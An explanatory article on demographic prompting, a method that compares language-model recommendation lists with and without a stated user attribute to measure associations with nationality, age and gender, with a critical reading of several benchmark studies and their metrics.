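# Demographic prompts as a test of which items language models associate with nationality, age and gender

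## What the test is and what it is meant to reveal

Demographic prompting is a method for studying large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. A researcher describes a person to the model by nationality, age, gender or a similar attribute, makes a request on that person's behalf, and compares the answer with the one the model gives without the description. If the request is for films, songs or universities, the comparison shows which items the model suggests more often for each group.

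In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to pick the 20 films that best suited a user from a list of 500 highly rated ones. They then repeated the request, adding only a short description of the user, such as "a girl" or "a boy". No prompt mentioned what the user liked. Averaged over five runs, action films made up about 35% of the list for the undescribed user, 14.8% for "a girl" and 40.5% for "a boy". The prompt with no description is the neutral prompt, which is the baseline for all the others.

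### From a prompt to a list

Older recommender systems work from records of behaviour. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, describe how these systems rely on user and item numbers and on collaborative filtering, which finds people whose past choices resemble yours and offers you what they chose. A language model can recommend items without such records. It uses what it learned from a vast body of writing to compute a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the list is complete. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, point out that the recommendations therefore depend on every part of the prompt, including details and wording the user gave no thought to.

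Some researchers let the model name any title. Others give it a fixed catalogue in the prompt and require it to choose from that. A catalogue gives every group the same options and makes the model's picks easy to compare across groups, but the test then cannot detect associations with films outside the catalogue.

In ordinary use, the prompt might also include what the user has already watched, heard, bought or rated. If it described a 25-year-old Brazilian woman who had just watched five horror films, a list full of horror would reveal little about how the model treats Brazilians. Without the films, only the description would set her apart from other users. Andre and colleagues raise a similar objection to earlier tests that asked for items connected with a particular singer, actor or director, because the name alone is a strong clue about taste.

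Even without a user history, the list reflects the model's general preferences among items and the prompt's phrasing as well as the demographic description, so the neutral prompt is indispensable. In *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, Saha and Choudhury (2025) scored such lists against viewing and listening records. They say the history-free request is meant to capture the model's "intrinsic tendency" to associate items with groups, which is a strong phrase for a tendency that can shift when the prompt is reworded.

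The same situation arises in real services. When someone joins a streaming service, it may know little more than the age and country they gave at sign-up, which engineers call the cold start problem. Andre and colleagues worry that a language model in this position will fall back on stereotypes, so that the service treats each newcomer as a typical member of a group. A poor film recommendation may only spoil an evening, but they also tested college recommendations, where a narrow list could affect someone's education and career. They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop. If women get romantic films because women tend to watch them, the next set of viewing records will show women watching romantic films.

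### Country, age and gender as stand-ins

Researchers use attributes like nationality partly as stand-ins for culture, which is much harder to specify. In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 90 papers on culture in language models and found that none explicitly defined culture and that they used proxies instead. A demographic proxy is a recorded attribute, such as country, language, religion, age or gender, that stands in for a person's cultural group. Attributes can also be combined, as in "Indian middle class". A semantic proxy, the survey's other category, is a subject in which groups differ, such as food, kinship terms or values. A study of one country's festivals uses both kinds of proxy, as does a recommendation test that varies the user's country and looks at films.

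Of the 90 papers, 37 used region and 35 used language. Country is a convenient but poor substitute for culture. Everyone belongs to several cultures, through profession, religion, politics, class and region, and which of them matters depends on the situation. Countries also vary widely within their borders. One of the surveyed studies covered only the Jakarta region because its authors thought a general culture was difficult to define even within Indonesia.

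Anthropologists distinguish between thin and thick description. A thin description is an outsider's report that people of type X do Y. A thick one also includes how those people explain what they do. "Koreans watch Korean dramas" is thin even if true. A recommendation list can only be thin too, because it pairs a title with a group label and leaves out why anyone would want to watch it.

Gender is an even odder stand-in for culture. Adilazuarda and colleagues observe that work on gender, race and religion mostly examines how models stereotype or target a group, and seldom the group's own culture. Results for "a girl" and "a Korean" may therefore need different interpretations, even if the prompts are otherwise identical.

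### Association as a gap between two probabilities

P(item) is the probability that the model chooses an item when the prompt doesn't describe the user, and P(item | group) is the probability that it chooses the same item when the prompt names a group. The association between the item and the group is the difference between these two probabilities.

Suppose a researcher sends the neutral prompt 1,000 times and a certain film appears in 20 of the lists, or 2%. She then sends the prompt for a Korean user 1,000 times, and the film appears in 100 lists, or 10%. The film is five times as likely to appear for a Korean user. She could also report a difference of eight percentage points, but the two measures can rank films differently. A film that rises from 40% to 48% also gains eight points, but it is only 1.2 times as likely to appear as before.

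A third film might appear in 90% of the lists under both prompts. Nearly every Korean user would receive it, but it would have no association with Koreans. A list for one group is therefore weak evidence by itself of what the model associates with that group, even if the list looks Korean.

Andre and colleagues explicitly treat the list for a user with some attribute as the top items of P(item | attribute), and the neutral list as the top items of P(item), with both distributions restricted to the catalogue. Because the lists include only top items, a list of 20 will not show the change if naming a group moves a film from 300th place to 30th. Five runs are also too few to establish how often the model selects a single title, since a film with a 10% chance of selection in each run has only about a 41% chance of appearing at all. Researchers who run few repetitions get around this by pooling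 titles into genres or countries of origin, or by measuring how much whole lists overlap.

The test measures associations relative to the model's default answers, which may not match the average across groups. In probability theory, P(item) is the average of P(item | group) over all groups, weighted by their size. A language model's answers need not obey this rule, because the neutral prompt is simply another prompt. If a model responds to an undescribed user much as it responds to an American, American associations will be close to zero and Korean ones large, whatever audiences in the two countries actually watch.

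Andre and colleagues call the gap "bias", and on their scale a perfectly unbiased model would return the same list to everybody. They concede that such a model might also be failing to personalize, and they ask whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalization or bias. Ma and colleagues similarly caution that a changed list may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences. "Association" is a safer word because it describes the gap without implying that it is either bias or legitimate personalization.

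### From counting words to describing users

The ratio itself is older than language models. Psychologists used to collect word associations by giving people a word and asking them to write down another; one influential study covered 200 words with a few thousand subjects. In 1989 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed counting words in newswire text instead. They took the probability of finding two words close together, divided it by the probability one would expect if the words were independent, and expressed the result as a logarithm to base 2:

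I(x, y) = log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

This is the base-2 logarithm of P(y | x) / P(y), the same comparison as in the film example. "Set" followed by "off" scored about 6, or 64 times chance. The Korean user's film, at five times the baseline, would score 2.3. Church and Hanks were mainly interested in dictionaries, but they noticed that "man" came before "woman" 209 times in their text and after it only 42 times. They described the asymmetries in their examples as ranging "from sexism to syntax".

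Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used word associations to test for prejudice in GloVe, a statistical model that represents each word as a point in space and places words with similar uses near each other. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories at speed and a quicker response counts as a stronger association. Their version replaces reaction time with the distance between two words, as the later study *A World Full of Stereotypes?* explains. Caliskan and colleagues reproduced a range of known human biases from web text alone. Some were harmless, such as attitudes to flowers and insects, and some were troubling, such as those about race. Others accurately reflected how men and women are distributed across careers, so a strong association could be true.

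The method failed on newer models because they give a word a different position in every sentence. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) applied the 2017 test to one of these models, Google's BERT, and found no significant associations in any of five categories. So they instead gave BERT the sentence "___ is a programmer" and recorded the probability of "he" in the blank. They then blanked out the profession too and recorded the probability of "he" again. Their measure, the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, found significant associations in all five categories. Dividing by the second probability removes the model's general preference for "he", just as the neutral prompt's baseline removes a film's general popularity.

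With chat models, researchers could name the group in the prompt and ask for an answer in plain words. Adilazuarda and colleagues describe the usual design, in which a model answers the same question with and without a cultural condition. One example asks whether people in a named country think it justifiable to claim government benefits to which they are not entitled. In a recommendation request, the model chooses among items instead of answering a survey question. Kurita and colleagues could read a probability directly from the model, but a researcher with a recommendation list has only a handful of outcomes from which to infer the probabilities.

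### Three meanings of "without being asked"

People often object that a chatbot uses their identity without being asked to. This complaint can refer to three situations. Kantharuban and colleagues compare explicit, implicit and undisclosed identity, and their example of a high-school student who wants advice on universities helps to distinguish the three.

The student may state an attribute without asking the model to use it. This can be hard to recognise, because a statement can also be a request. Kantharuban and colleagues treat "keep in mind, I am Black" as a sign that the student wants the information used, which seems right, but the student could also mention the same fact in passing, or a platform could add it from a profile the student filled in years ago. A researcher's prompt that contains only "the user is a girl" includes no instruction to use or ignore that fact.

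The student may instead only imply the attribute, by mentioning that she volunteers for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, or by writing in a dialect that many readers link with one group. She may not realise that she has disclosed anything. As Kantharuban and colleagues remark, anyone can play basketball, so an inference from such hints may be wrong.

Finally, the prompt may contain no sign of identity. The model then has no named group to associate items with, so the list reflects its general preferences. Those can still suit some students better than others. In the example from Kantharuban and colleagues, the model recommended prestigious universities that had historically admitted mostly white students to the student who disclosed nothing.

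### Stereotype and prototypical behaviour

An association doesn't show whether the model has learned a fact about the group or a caricature of it, however the model is given the attribute. *To Generate or Discriminate?* (Pandey, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) distinguishes the two with terms from psychology. Prototypical behaviour is what is most frequent in a group, with room for variation and exceptions. A stereotype is an oversimplified and often exaggerated belief about what the group's members do or like.

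If six in ten Korean users of a service have watched a film, compared with two in ten of all users, a model that includes the film in 60% of its lists for Korean users matches the real proportion. A model that includes it in every list also shows an association in the right direction, but overstates it. This does not necessarily mean that the second model has a cruder representation of Koreans. When the prompt gives only a nationality, the film that most Koreans watch is the best single guess for each of them, so the task favours uniform lists.

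The exaggeration is easier to identify when a model follows the group pattern despite evidence about the individual. Pandey and colleagues asked models to predict which phrases in English book reviews would puzzle readers from India, Mexico and the United States. All the models flagged "FDA", the American food and drug regulator, even for readers whose histories suggested that they knew American culture well. The researchers also stress that every user shows some behaviour outside the group's norm. A prompt without a user's history gives the model no evidence of such exceptions, and the output doesn't show how common they are. A researcher would need records of what group members actually watched or heard to measure this.

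## Predictions from demographics alone, scored against viewing and listening records

Saha and Choudhury had such records for both films (MovieLens) and music (Last.fm). They used them to measure generalization, a model's ability to handle cases absent from its training data, rather than to study stereotypes. They argued that predicting people's choices tests this better than exam-style questions, whose answers a model may have memorised, though MovieLens and Last.fm are also public, so the models may have been trained on them. Most of the prompts included a history, but a few gave only a demographic description, and these show how well a model predicts a group's behaviour from that alone.

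### The groups and the prompts

The film records came from MovieLens, a dataset with 1 million ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 users, and each user's age, gender and occupation. Saha and Choudhury removed users who gave their occupation as "other" and kept only combinations of age, gender and occupation with at least 30 users. The music records came from Last.fm and covered nearly 1,000 listeners, with their age, gender and country. Most countries had few listeners, so the researchers grouped listeners by continent. They kept those with at least 5,000 recorded interactions who came from Europe, North America, South America or the United Kingdom, which they counted separately.

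The study did not test nationality itself. It used age, gender and occupation as proxies for films, and gender and continent for music. The researchers also count 17 music prompts that named a country and included no listening history, but they draw no conclusion about any particular country, and the country in a listener's profile may not be the listener's nationality. Their filter also removed everyone from Asia and Africa, so these data can't show whether a model is right about what Koreans listen to.

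Each prompt listed 50 candidates, and the model had to choose and rank ten. To build the list, the researchers found the users who fitted the description, then drew 25 items at random from everything those users had watched or heard and another 25 from the items none of them had. The target was each candidate's share of the group's ratings or plays, so half the targets were zero. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, each answered about 5,000 prompts for films and a similar number for music. A baseline picked ten of the 50 at random.

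There were three setups:

- Setup A gave the model demographics and a history, for example self-employed women aged 25 to 30 who had watched *Titanic* and *Pather Panchali*.
- Setup B gave only a history of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 20 items. The group was everyone who had used at least 60% of them.
- Setup C gave only demographics, and the group was everyone who fitted the description.

The researchers call the prompts without a history defaults. Some named a demographic proxy, and the phrase "intrinsic tendency" refers to these. The neutral prompt named no proxy and asked for ten items from the list, which the researchers say captures the model's "inherent affinity" for those items. They used it only once for films and once for music, and their account of it is muddled, since the same passage says that the model received all the proxies combined. Of the film prompts, 78 had no history: 7 named an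 age group, 2 a gender, 17 an occupation, 51 a combination of all three, and one named nothing.

Saha and Choudhury's labels for the setups don't match their own theory. In the theory, a task is a weak test of generalization if the right answer is the same for everybody, as in school mathematics, an average test if the answer depends on the group, and a strong test if it depends on the individual. They label the demographics-only setup "weakest", demographics with history "average" and history alone "strongest". By their definitions, demographics alone should be an average test, because men and women watch different films. The setups with a history are arguably average tests too, since each target pools the records of at least three people. The label matters because passing the weakest test is unremarkable, while a model that passes an average test should have learned how groups differ, which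 is a much larger claim.

### How they scored a list

The score compares two quantities. The first is the entropy of the group's behaviour, which measures how evenly the group spreads its choices:

H(group) = −Σ p(item | group) log p(item | group)

The sum runs over the candidates, and p comes from the records. Entropy is low if a few items receive most of the ratings and high if many items share them equally. With 25 used items, it cannot exceed log 25, or 3.22 in natural logarithms.

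The second is the cross-entropy, which replaces the probability inside the logarithm with the model's own, written q:

H(group, model) = −Σ p(item | group) log q(item | group)

Cross-entropy equals entropy if the model's probabilities match the records exactly. Otherwise it is higher, and Saha and Choudhury take a smaller gap between the two as a sign of better generalization.

But the researchers never observed q, because the models returned ten titles in order without probabilities. They used the target's probabilities instead, sorting its 50 values from highest to lowest and assigning the top ten to the model's ten picks. They assigned the remaining values to the 40 items the model left out, in the best possible order. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic.

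A small example shows what the procedure does. Suppose there are four candidates, the model may pick one, and it picks the second.

| Candidate | Share in the records | Probability credited to the model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Second (picked) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 |

The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03. The cross-entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.13. If the model had given the first item a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.3, it would have scored 1.03, the lowest possible cross-entropy.

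Suppose the shares are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. If the model picks any of the first three items, that item and the other two each receive 1/3, and the score is perfect. When a group spreads its choices evenly among the items it uses, the model only has to avoid the items nobody used to score perfectly.

If the model does pick an unused item, that item takes a share that belonged to a used one. The used item then has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the cross-entropy infinite. In the real test, each unused item among the ten leaves one used item with probability zero. The published curves are finite, so Saha and Choudhury must have dealt with the zeros, perhaps by substituting a very small number, but they do not explain how. Their choice would determine how heavily an unused item counts against the model, and probably much of the score.

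Borrowing the probabilities also hides exaggeration. Suppose the model in the first example actually gave the second item 90% and the others 4%, 4% and 2%. Its true cross-entropy would be 2.28, but the procedure would still report 1.13. The method therefore can't distinguish a model that has learned what is typical of a group from one that has learned a stereotype if both rank the same titles in the same order.

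Researchers can sometimes read a model's probabilities directly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, did this with open models answering survey questions from 131 countries, using the probabilities each model gave to the first piece of its answer. With only the country in the prompt, the distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one was 0.32 to 0.42, depending on the model. It fell to between 0.27 and 0.29 when they divided each country into demographic groups and had a model write several viewpoints for each group. The surveys covered opinions rather than purchases or plays, and the method is easier to apply to a question with a few fixed answers than to a ranking of ten films, but it could have given at least partial probabilities for Llama.

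### Broad groups, narrow groups and music

Saha and Choudhury plotted cross-entropy against entropy. A perfect model's results would lie on the diagonal. They expected real models to follow the diagonal where entropy was high, then level off or turn upwards as entropy fell. They called the point where this change begins the inflection point. The lower it is, the better the model handles specific tastes.

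For films, all three models had lower inflection points than the random baseline in every setup. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and Llama was only slightly better than chance. With demographics alone, the curves almost followed the diagonal. The researchers concluded that models can generalize from broad descriptions but fail as fewer people fit the description. Adding demographics to a history also lowered the inflection point, which they took as a sign that cultural information helps.

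Music was much harder to predict. The predictions deviated from the diagonal in all three setups, and Llama's were close to random. GPT-4o did best, with a lower inflection point when it had only demographics. Saha and Choudhury suggest this is because people play far more songs than they watch films, or because gender and continent are poor guides to musical taste.

The curves for demographics alone rest on very little data. The researchers divided the entropy scale into 200 bins, averaged the scores in each, smoothed the results with a rolling average over 30 points and fitted a fourth-degree polynomial. Each model had only 78 film prompts without a viewing history, so most of the bins must have been empty, and the position of any bend in the curves is imprecise.

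Saha and Choudhury's reading of low entropy as a sign of a small group is also doubtful for films, where low entropy may instead indicate a large group that concentrates on hits. A MovieLens user rates a film once, so three users can give it at most three ratings. If 15 of the 25 films used have one rating, seven have two and three have three, the entropy is 3.12, close to the maximum. In a group of thousands, five hits might have 1,500 ratings each and the other 20 films 50 each, for an entropy of 2.13. Their reading is more plausible for music, where one listener can play a favourite hundreds of times.

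The results for each proxy are more direct evidence about narrow groups. For music, combining gender with continent lowered the target entropy but raised the cross-entropy, so the gap between them widened. For films, cross-entropy rose when the prompt combined age, gender and occupation with a history. Cross-entropy also rose with longer histories in both domains, which the researchers attribute to models' difficulty using context.

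### Knowing the group or knowing what is famous

A model might do well on broad groups simply by picking famous films. This is a possible, simpler explanation for the near-perfect film curves for demographics alone, but it is an inference from the study's design, and Saha and Choudhury did not test it.

Half of the catalogue in the prompt for men consists of films that no man in the filtered dataset rated. *RecRankerEval* (2025), a study of language models as recommenders, counts 3,706 rated films in the same dataset, so only about 200 of the roughly 3,900 have no ratings. A film that none of the thousands of men rated is almost certainly obscure. The other half of the catalogue is a random draw from the films men did rate, and some of those will be hits. A model that picked the ten most famous titles would therefore avoid nearly all the films no man rated, even if it had no information about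 men's preferences. Beating the random baseline proves little, because on average half its picks are films no man rated, and it has about a one in 3,000 chance of avoiding them all.

An example in the study's appendix illustrates this, although it also includes a viewing history. The user is a male clerical worker aged 25 to 34. The candidate films include *The Matrix*, *Saving Private Ryan* and *Independence Day*, but also *Among Giants*, *The Bloody Child* and *The Sticky Fingers of Time*. Most people could guess which of these films male clerks had seen, and they would make the same guesses for female teachers.

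Knowledge of popularity alone would also produce good scores for broad groups, worse ones for narrow groups and poor ones for music, which is the pattern that Saha and Choudhury attribute to the limits of generalization. MovieLens users rated about 166 films each on average, so a group of 30 would produce about 5,000 ratings, many of them for the same hits. Such a group leaves plenty of well-known films unrated, and a model that relies on fame will pick some of them. Music may be harder for a similar reason. If most tracks in the catalogue are obscure, a song that someone in the group played is no more famous than one that nobody played.

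Other recommendation tests suggest this worry is realistic. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) reports that items of below-average popularity made up only 15.4% of the models' correct predictions. In *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026), a plain popularity ranking put a relevant item in its top ten 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a system that used a language model to reorder candidates. The comparison was uneven, because an earlier step had discarded most of the relevant items before the language model was applied. The popularity ranking's result still shows how well a recommender can do for new users without knowing anything about them.

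The clearest parallel comes from education, where *Learning the Platform, Not the Learner* (2026) tested whether models could pick a student's next activity out of 20 candidates. When the 19 wrong candidates were random, a small model ranked the right one first 60.0% of the time on one dataset. A rule that only counted words shared with the previous activity's name scored 59.4%. When the wrong candidates were harder ones that were themselves popular activities, the score from ranking by popularity fell to 1.0% on that dataset, below the 5% expected by chance. The paper concludes that a model's score on random candidates can't be interpreted without scoring simple rules on the same candidates.

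An obvious simple baseline for films is to rank them by total number of ratings. If this baseline scored as well as GPT-4o on the same catalogues, GPT-4o's success on broad groups would be no evidence that the model had learned anything about those groups. If GPT-4o scored better, the difference might still come from general knowledge of films. Testing a neutral prompt with the same catalogue would help check this, because models can beat random guessing with no information about the user. *PrivacySIM* (2026) found that they did so when predicting people's privacy choices, and that demographics alone added less than any other single kind of personal information.

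The most decisive control would keep the catalogue fixed and change only the group. A researcher could request one list for women and another for men from the same 50 films, then score both against the women's records. A model that has learned only popularity would return the same list twice and get the same score. If it has learned something about women's tastes, the list for women should score better. In the four-item example, suppose the shares are women's and men prefer the second item. The list for women then scores 1.03 and the list for men 1.13, so knowledge of women's tastes can improve the score by at most 0.10. Avoiding the fourth item, which nobody used, also improves the score but requires no knowledge of either group. The researcher should therefore leave out the unused films and choose ones that both groups watched, but at different rates.

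### Later comparisons with what people do and like

*ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the unused items. In one of its tasks, the model is told only the users' demographic group, such as men aged 56 and over or, for music, men aged 18 to 24 from Bulgaria. It is then given a set of titles and four possible splits of the group's ratings, playing time or plays among them. One split is real, and the researchers made the other three by shifting its shares between titles. Guessing would pick the real one 25% of the time.

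| Model | Films (54 questions) | Games (27 questions) | Music (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.5% | 37.0% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 22.2% | 10.0% |

The two larger models score far above chance on films, and Llama is again close to guessing. GPT-5.5 answered just seven of the 20 music questions correctly, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in five. Films again look easier than music, but with so few questions the size of the difference is very uncertain.

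The popularity objection is weaker here but still applies. A model could favour whichever option gives the largest shares to the best-known titles, and none of the benchmark's 33 tasks repeats the question with the group removed. When Kim and colleagues trained a small model on the music version of the task, its accuracy on games rose by 37 percentage points, which they interpret as a skill that carries over between domains. The model may instead have learned something about popularity in general, or about how a real set of shares differs from a shuffled one, since knowing which bands young Bulgarian men listen to should be little help in predicting who plays *Animal Crossing*.

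Unlike the two studies above, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure whether models exaggerate in *Tastes without distinction*, although they use stated tastes instead of listening records. They took 9,249 respondents to a 2012 American arts survey and described each one to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 by age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models then said, as that person, whether they liked each of 17 kinds of music, 15 or 30 times per respondent.

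Real women were 10.7 percentage points more likely than comparable men to like Broadway musicals. Among the simulated respondents, the gap was about 56 points. For pop music, the real gap was 8.3 points and the simulated gap was about 41. Women in the survey were also 5.4 points more likely than men to like country music, but the simulated respondents showed almost no difference. The simulated respondents also liked too many genres, between 40% and 46% on average, compared with 24% for real respondents. A method that takes its probabilities from the records would have missed the inflated gaps, since the models often had the direction right.

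Some evidence suggests that demographic details carry useful information. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) had models play consumers and rate product ideas, then compared the ratings with those from real surveys. With demographic descriptions, one model reached 92% on the study's measure of agreement, compared with 50% without them. The simulated consumers followed real differences between age groups better than those between men and women or between regions. However, the surveys measured intentions to buy rather than purchases. Without a description, the model also rated products more favourably in general and distinguished less between them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the model any person to imitate, whatever that person's age or gender.

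## Recommendation lists with and without a stated attribute

A researcher without viewing records can still compare the list a model gives for a described user with the list it gives when no attribute is stated. The two prompts differ only in that attribute, so she treats it as the cause of any difference between the lists. This paired design takes few resources and works for any kind of item, but it can't show whether either list matches anyone's actual preferences.

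### Earlier versions of the design

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called FaiRLLM on this idea in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?*. Their neutral prompt described the user as "a fan of" a particular singer or film director and asked for 20 titles. The paired prompt added an attribute, such as making the user an African fan of the same singer. They combined 500 singers and 500 directors with eight attributes, including race, religion, country and age. They also set ChatGPT to give its most probable answer, which removes most of the randomness.

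The music lists changed little when every prompt named a favourite artist, probably because fans of a singer get mostly that singer's songs, whatever their group. On average, 16 to 18 of the 20 songs stayed the same, depending on the group. For films, it was 10 to 15.

Zhang and colleagues treated a difference between groups as unfair, rather than the change itself. They measured how much each group's lists had in common with the neutral lists, then took the gap between the closest group and the furthest one. Among continents, the lists for Africans were furthest from the neutral lists. The widest gap for music was between religions, at less than one song in 20, and the widest for films was between countries, at three or four films. Any extra word in a prompt may displace a few titles. If it displaces as many for Americans as for Africans, the subtraction cancels the effect, an advantage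 that later work gave up.

But the gap can also miss large differences. Suppose the boys' list contains ten of the 20 neutral films, the girls' list contains the other ten, and the rest of their films don't overlap either. Both lists are equally close to the neutral list, so the unfairness score is zero, although boys and girls get entirely different films.

Deldjoo and Di Noia (2024), in *CFaiRLLM*, tried to distinguish good personalisation from bias. They gave the model part of a real user's history from MovieLens or Last.fm and checked its recommendations against other items the user liked. In their example, mentioning that the user is a woman produces a rather different list of films from the neutral one, but they count this as fair because both lists contain equally many films she liked. Describing her as a teenage girl produces a list close to the neutral one but with none of the films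 she liked, which they count as unfair. This is a better test of whether a service treats its users well, but a worse test of what the model associates with women, because the history also shapes every list.

Das and Sakib (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, used prompts that included no user history. They asked GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to recommend 25 films, songs or books for a named person, such as Ashley, a 40-year-old female chef, or Mateo from South America. GPT then sorted the titles into genres, and the researchers compared the genre shares of different people. Their basic prompts always described someone, so these comparisons have no neutral baseline. Some comparisons also change several attributes at once, and the first names are cues as well. For example, one compares a 20-year-old male entrepreneur with a 30-year-old female musician,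 so age, gender or occupation could explain why they get different books.

### The cold-start benchmark

In 2025, Andre and colleagues combined a neutral baseline with prompts that gave no information about taste. They built three catalogues of 500 items each. Recommender systems typically rerank about 1,000 items, but in early trials the models could not handle a list that long. The films were among the highest rated on IMDb, listed under their English titles. The songs came from playlists of critically acclaimed tracks, 100 for each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The colleges came from the 2023 QS World University Rankings, which covered more than 1,400 institutions.

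The models tested were Gemma 3 in three sizes, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. Each model ranked its 20 picks. The attributes included gender, religion (such as "a Buddhist") and nationality (such as "a German"). The five runs of each request differed only in the random seed, the starting number for the program's random choices.

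They do not report whether they shuffled the catalogue between requests. Ma and colleagues list candidate order among the design choices that can affect a recommendation. If a model tends to pick titles near the top of the catalogue, everyone will get similar lists, and the scores will make the model look unaffected by gender or nationality when its choices depend mainly on position.

### Three ways to compare two lists

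Andre and colleagues took three similarity measures from Zhang and colleagues and subtracted each from 1 to get a divergence. The simplest is overlap, also called Jaccard similarity or intersection over union (IOU). If A is the list for the group and B is the neutral list, then

IOU divergence = 1 − |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|)

where |A ∩ B| is the number of items on both lists. The denominator is the number of different items on the two lists together.

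With Gemma 3 4B, the average divergence for films was 0.55, which means that about 12 of the 20 films stayed the same. Two lists of 20 that share 12 films contain 28 different films between them, so their divergence is 1 − 12/28, or 0.57. If they share 13, it is 1 − 13/27, or 0.52. The divergence is higher than the fraction of films replaced because each replacement removes a film from the shared set and also adds one to the total.

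SERP takes account of an item's rank on the group's list but not on the neutral list. It was adapted from a score for misinformation on search result pages, hence the name. The first item on the group's list gets 20 points, the second 19, and so on down to one for the last, for a total of 210. The similarity is the share of those points that belongs to items also on the neutral list.

PRAG (pairwise ranking accuracy gap) compares the order of items on the group's list and the neutral list. The similarity is the share of the 190 pairs of items on the group's list that are in the same order on the neutral list. An item missing from the neutral list counts as ranked below everything on it.

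### A problem with the SERP scores

For songs, Gemma 3 4B had an IOU divergence of 0.27, which means that about 17 of the 20 songs stayed the same. The published SERP divergence is 0.77, but three new songs can only produce a value between 0.03 and 0.27. The list loses 20 + 19 + 18 = 57 of the 210 points if the new songs take the top three places, and six points if they take the bottom three.

Averaging over many attributes doesn't explain this, since it raises the limit only to about 0.28. Incomplete lists could explain it in principle, but even identical lists would score this badly only if they stopped after two or three songs.

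The 2023 results show the same oddity. Zhang and colleagues report an overlap similarity of up to 0.80 for music, or about 18 shared songs. That should put SERP similarity at 0.81 or more, but their highest SERP similarity is 0.25. CVS Health's *Recommendation Metrics*, which documents a software package that implements these measures, includes sample output with a SERP similarity of 0.29 and an overlap of 0.82.

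A scaling error would account for all three. If a program multiplied by one half instead of two, and also counted ranks from zero, two identical lists of 20 would score 0.27 instead of 1, and the lowest possible divergence would be 0.73. The average SERP divergences that Andre and colleagues report all lie between 0.76 and 0.89, which is consistent with that minimum. Correcting the 0.77 for songs gives about 0.16, well within the possible range. This explanation is only an inference from the published numbers. If it is right, readers can still compare SERP scores with each other, but not with IOU or PRAG scores, and attributes no longer appear to have a huge effect on the top of the list.

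A smaller problem is that the PRAG formula, as Andre and colleagues print it, has a denominator of 420 instead of 190, so identical lists would have a divergence of 0.55. They report 0.20 for Gemma 3 4B's songs, so they must have calculated it differently, and the formula is probably a misprint.

### Model size and erratic output

The IOU scores have neither problem. The table gives the average divergence over all attributes, with the approximate number of shared items in brackets.

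| Model | Films | Songs | Colleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.78 (7) | 0.73 (9) | 0.59 (12) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 (12) | 0.27 (17) | 0.55 (12) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.75 (8) | 0.66 (10) | 0.65 (10) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 (13) | 0.46 (14) | 0.50 (13) |

Andre and colleagues conclude that bias does not simply rise or fall with model size, since the middle Gemma model has the lowest scores. But they also say that the smallest model, with 1B parameters, struggled to follow the instructions and keep to the catalogue. A title from outside the catalogue counts as a difference just like a stereotyped choice, so this model's high scores may mostly reflect its difficulty with the task.

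Llama had a similar fault. It sometimes repeated a song several times in one list, which is partly why the researchers chose Gemma for their other tests. If a list of 20 lines contains only five different songs, and all five are on the neutral list, the overlap is 5/20 and the divergence 0.75, even though none of the songs are specific to the group. When Zhang and colleagues wrote their prompts in Chinese, ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English film titles at random, which by itself lowered the overlap.

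A model may give different lists when it answers the same prompt twice. Andre and colleagues don't report a comparison between two neutral runs, so we don't know how much of each score is random variation. If two neutral film lists typically had a divergence of 0.45, they would share about 14 films, and the 0.55 for a described user would represent fewer than two further changes. If neutral lists were nearly identical, something other than random variation would have to explain all eight changes. The 4B model's song lists offer some reassurance, because random variation is unlikely to account for more than the 0.27 observed. For its film lists, the same reasoning means random variation could account for as much as 0.55.

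Researchers can separate the effect of an attribute from random variation by comparing neutral runs with each other, and runs for the same group with each other, then checking how much larger the differences between groups are. This requires several runs per prompt, but Ma and colleagues note that many studies of fairness in these systems report only one. Zhang and colleagues switched off the randomness, which makes a result repeatable but doesn't show whether a harmless change of wording would alter the list as much as the attribute does.

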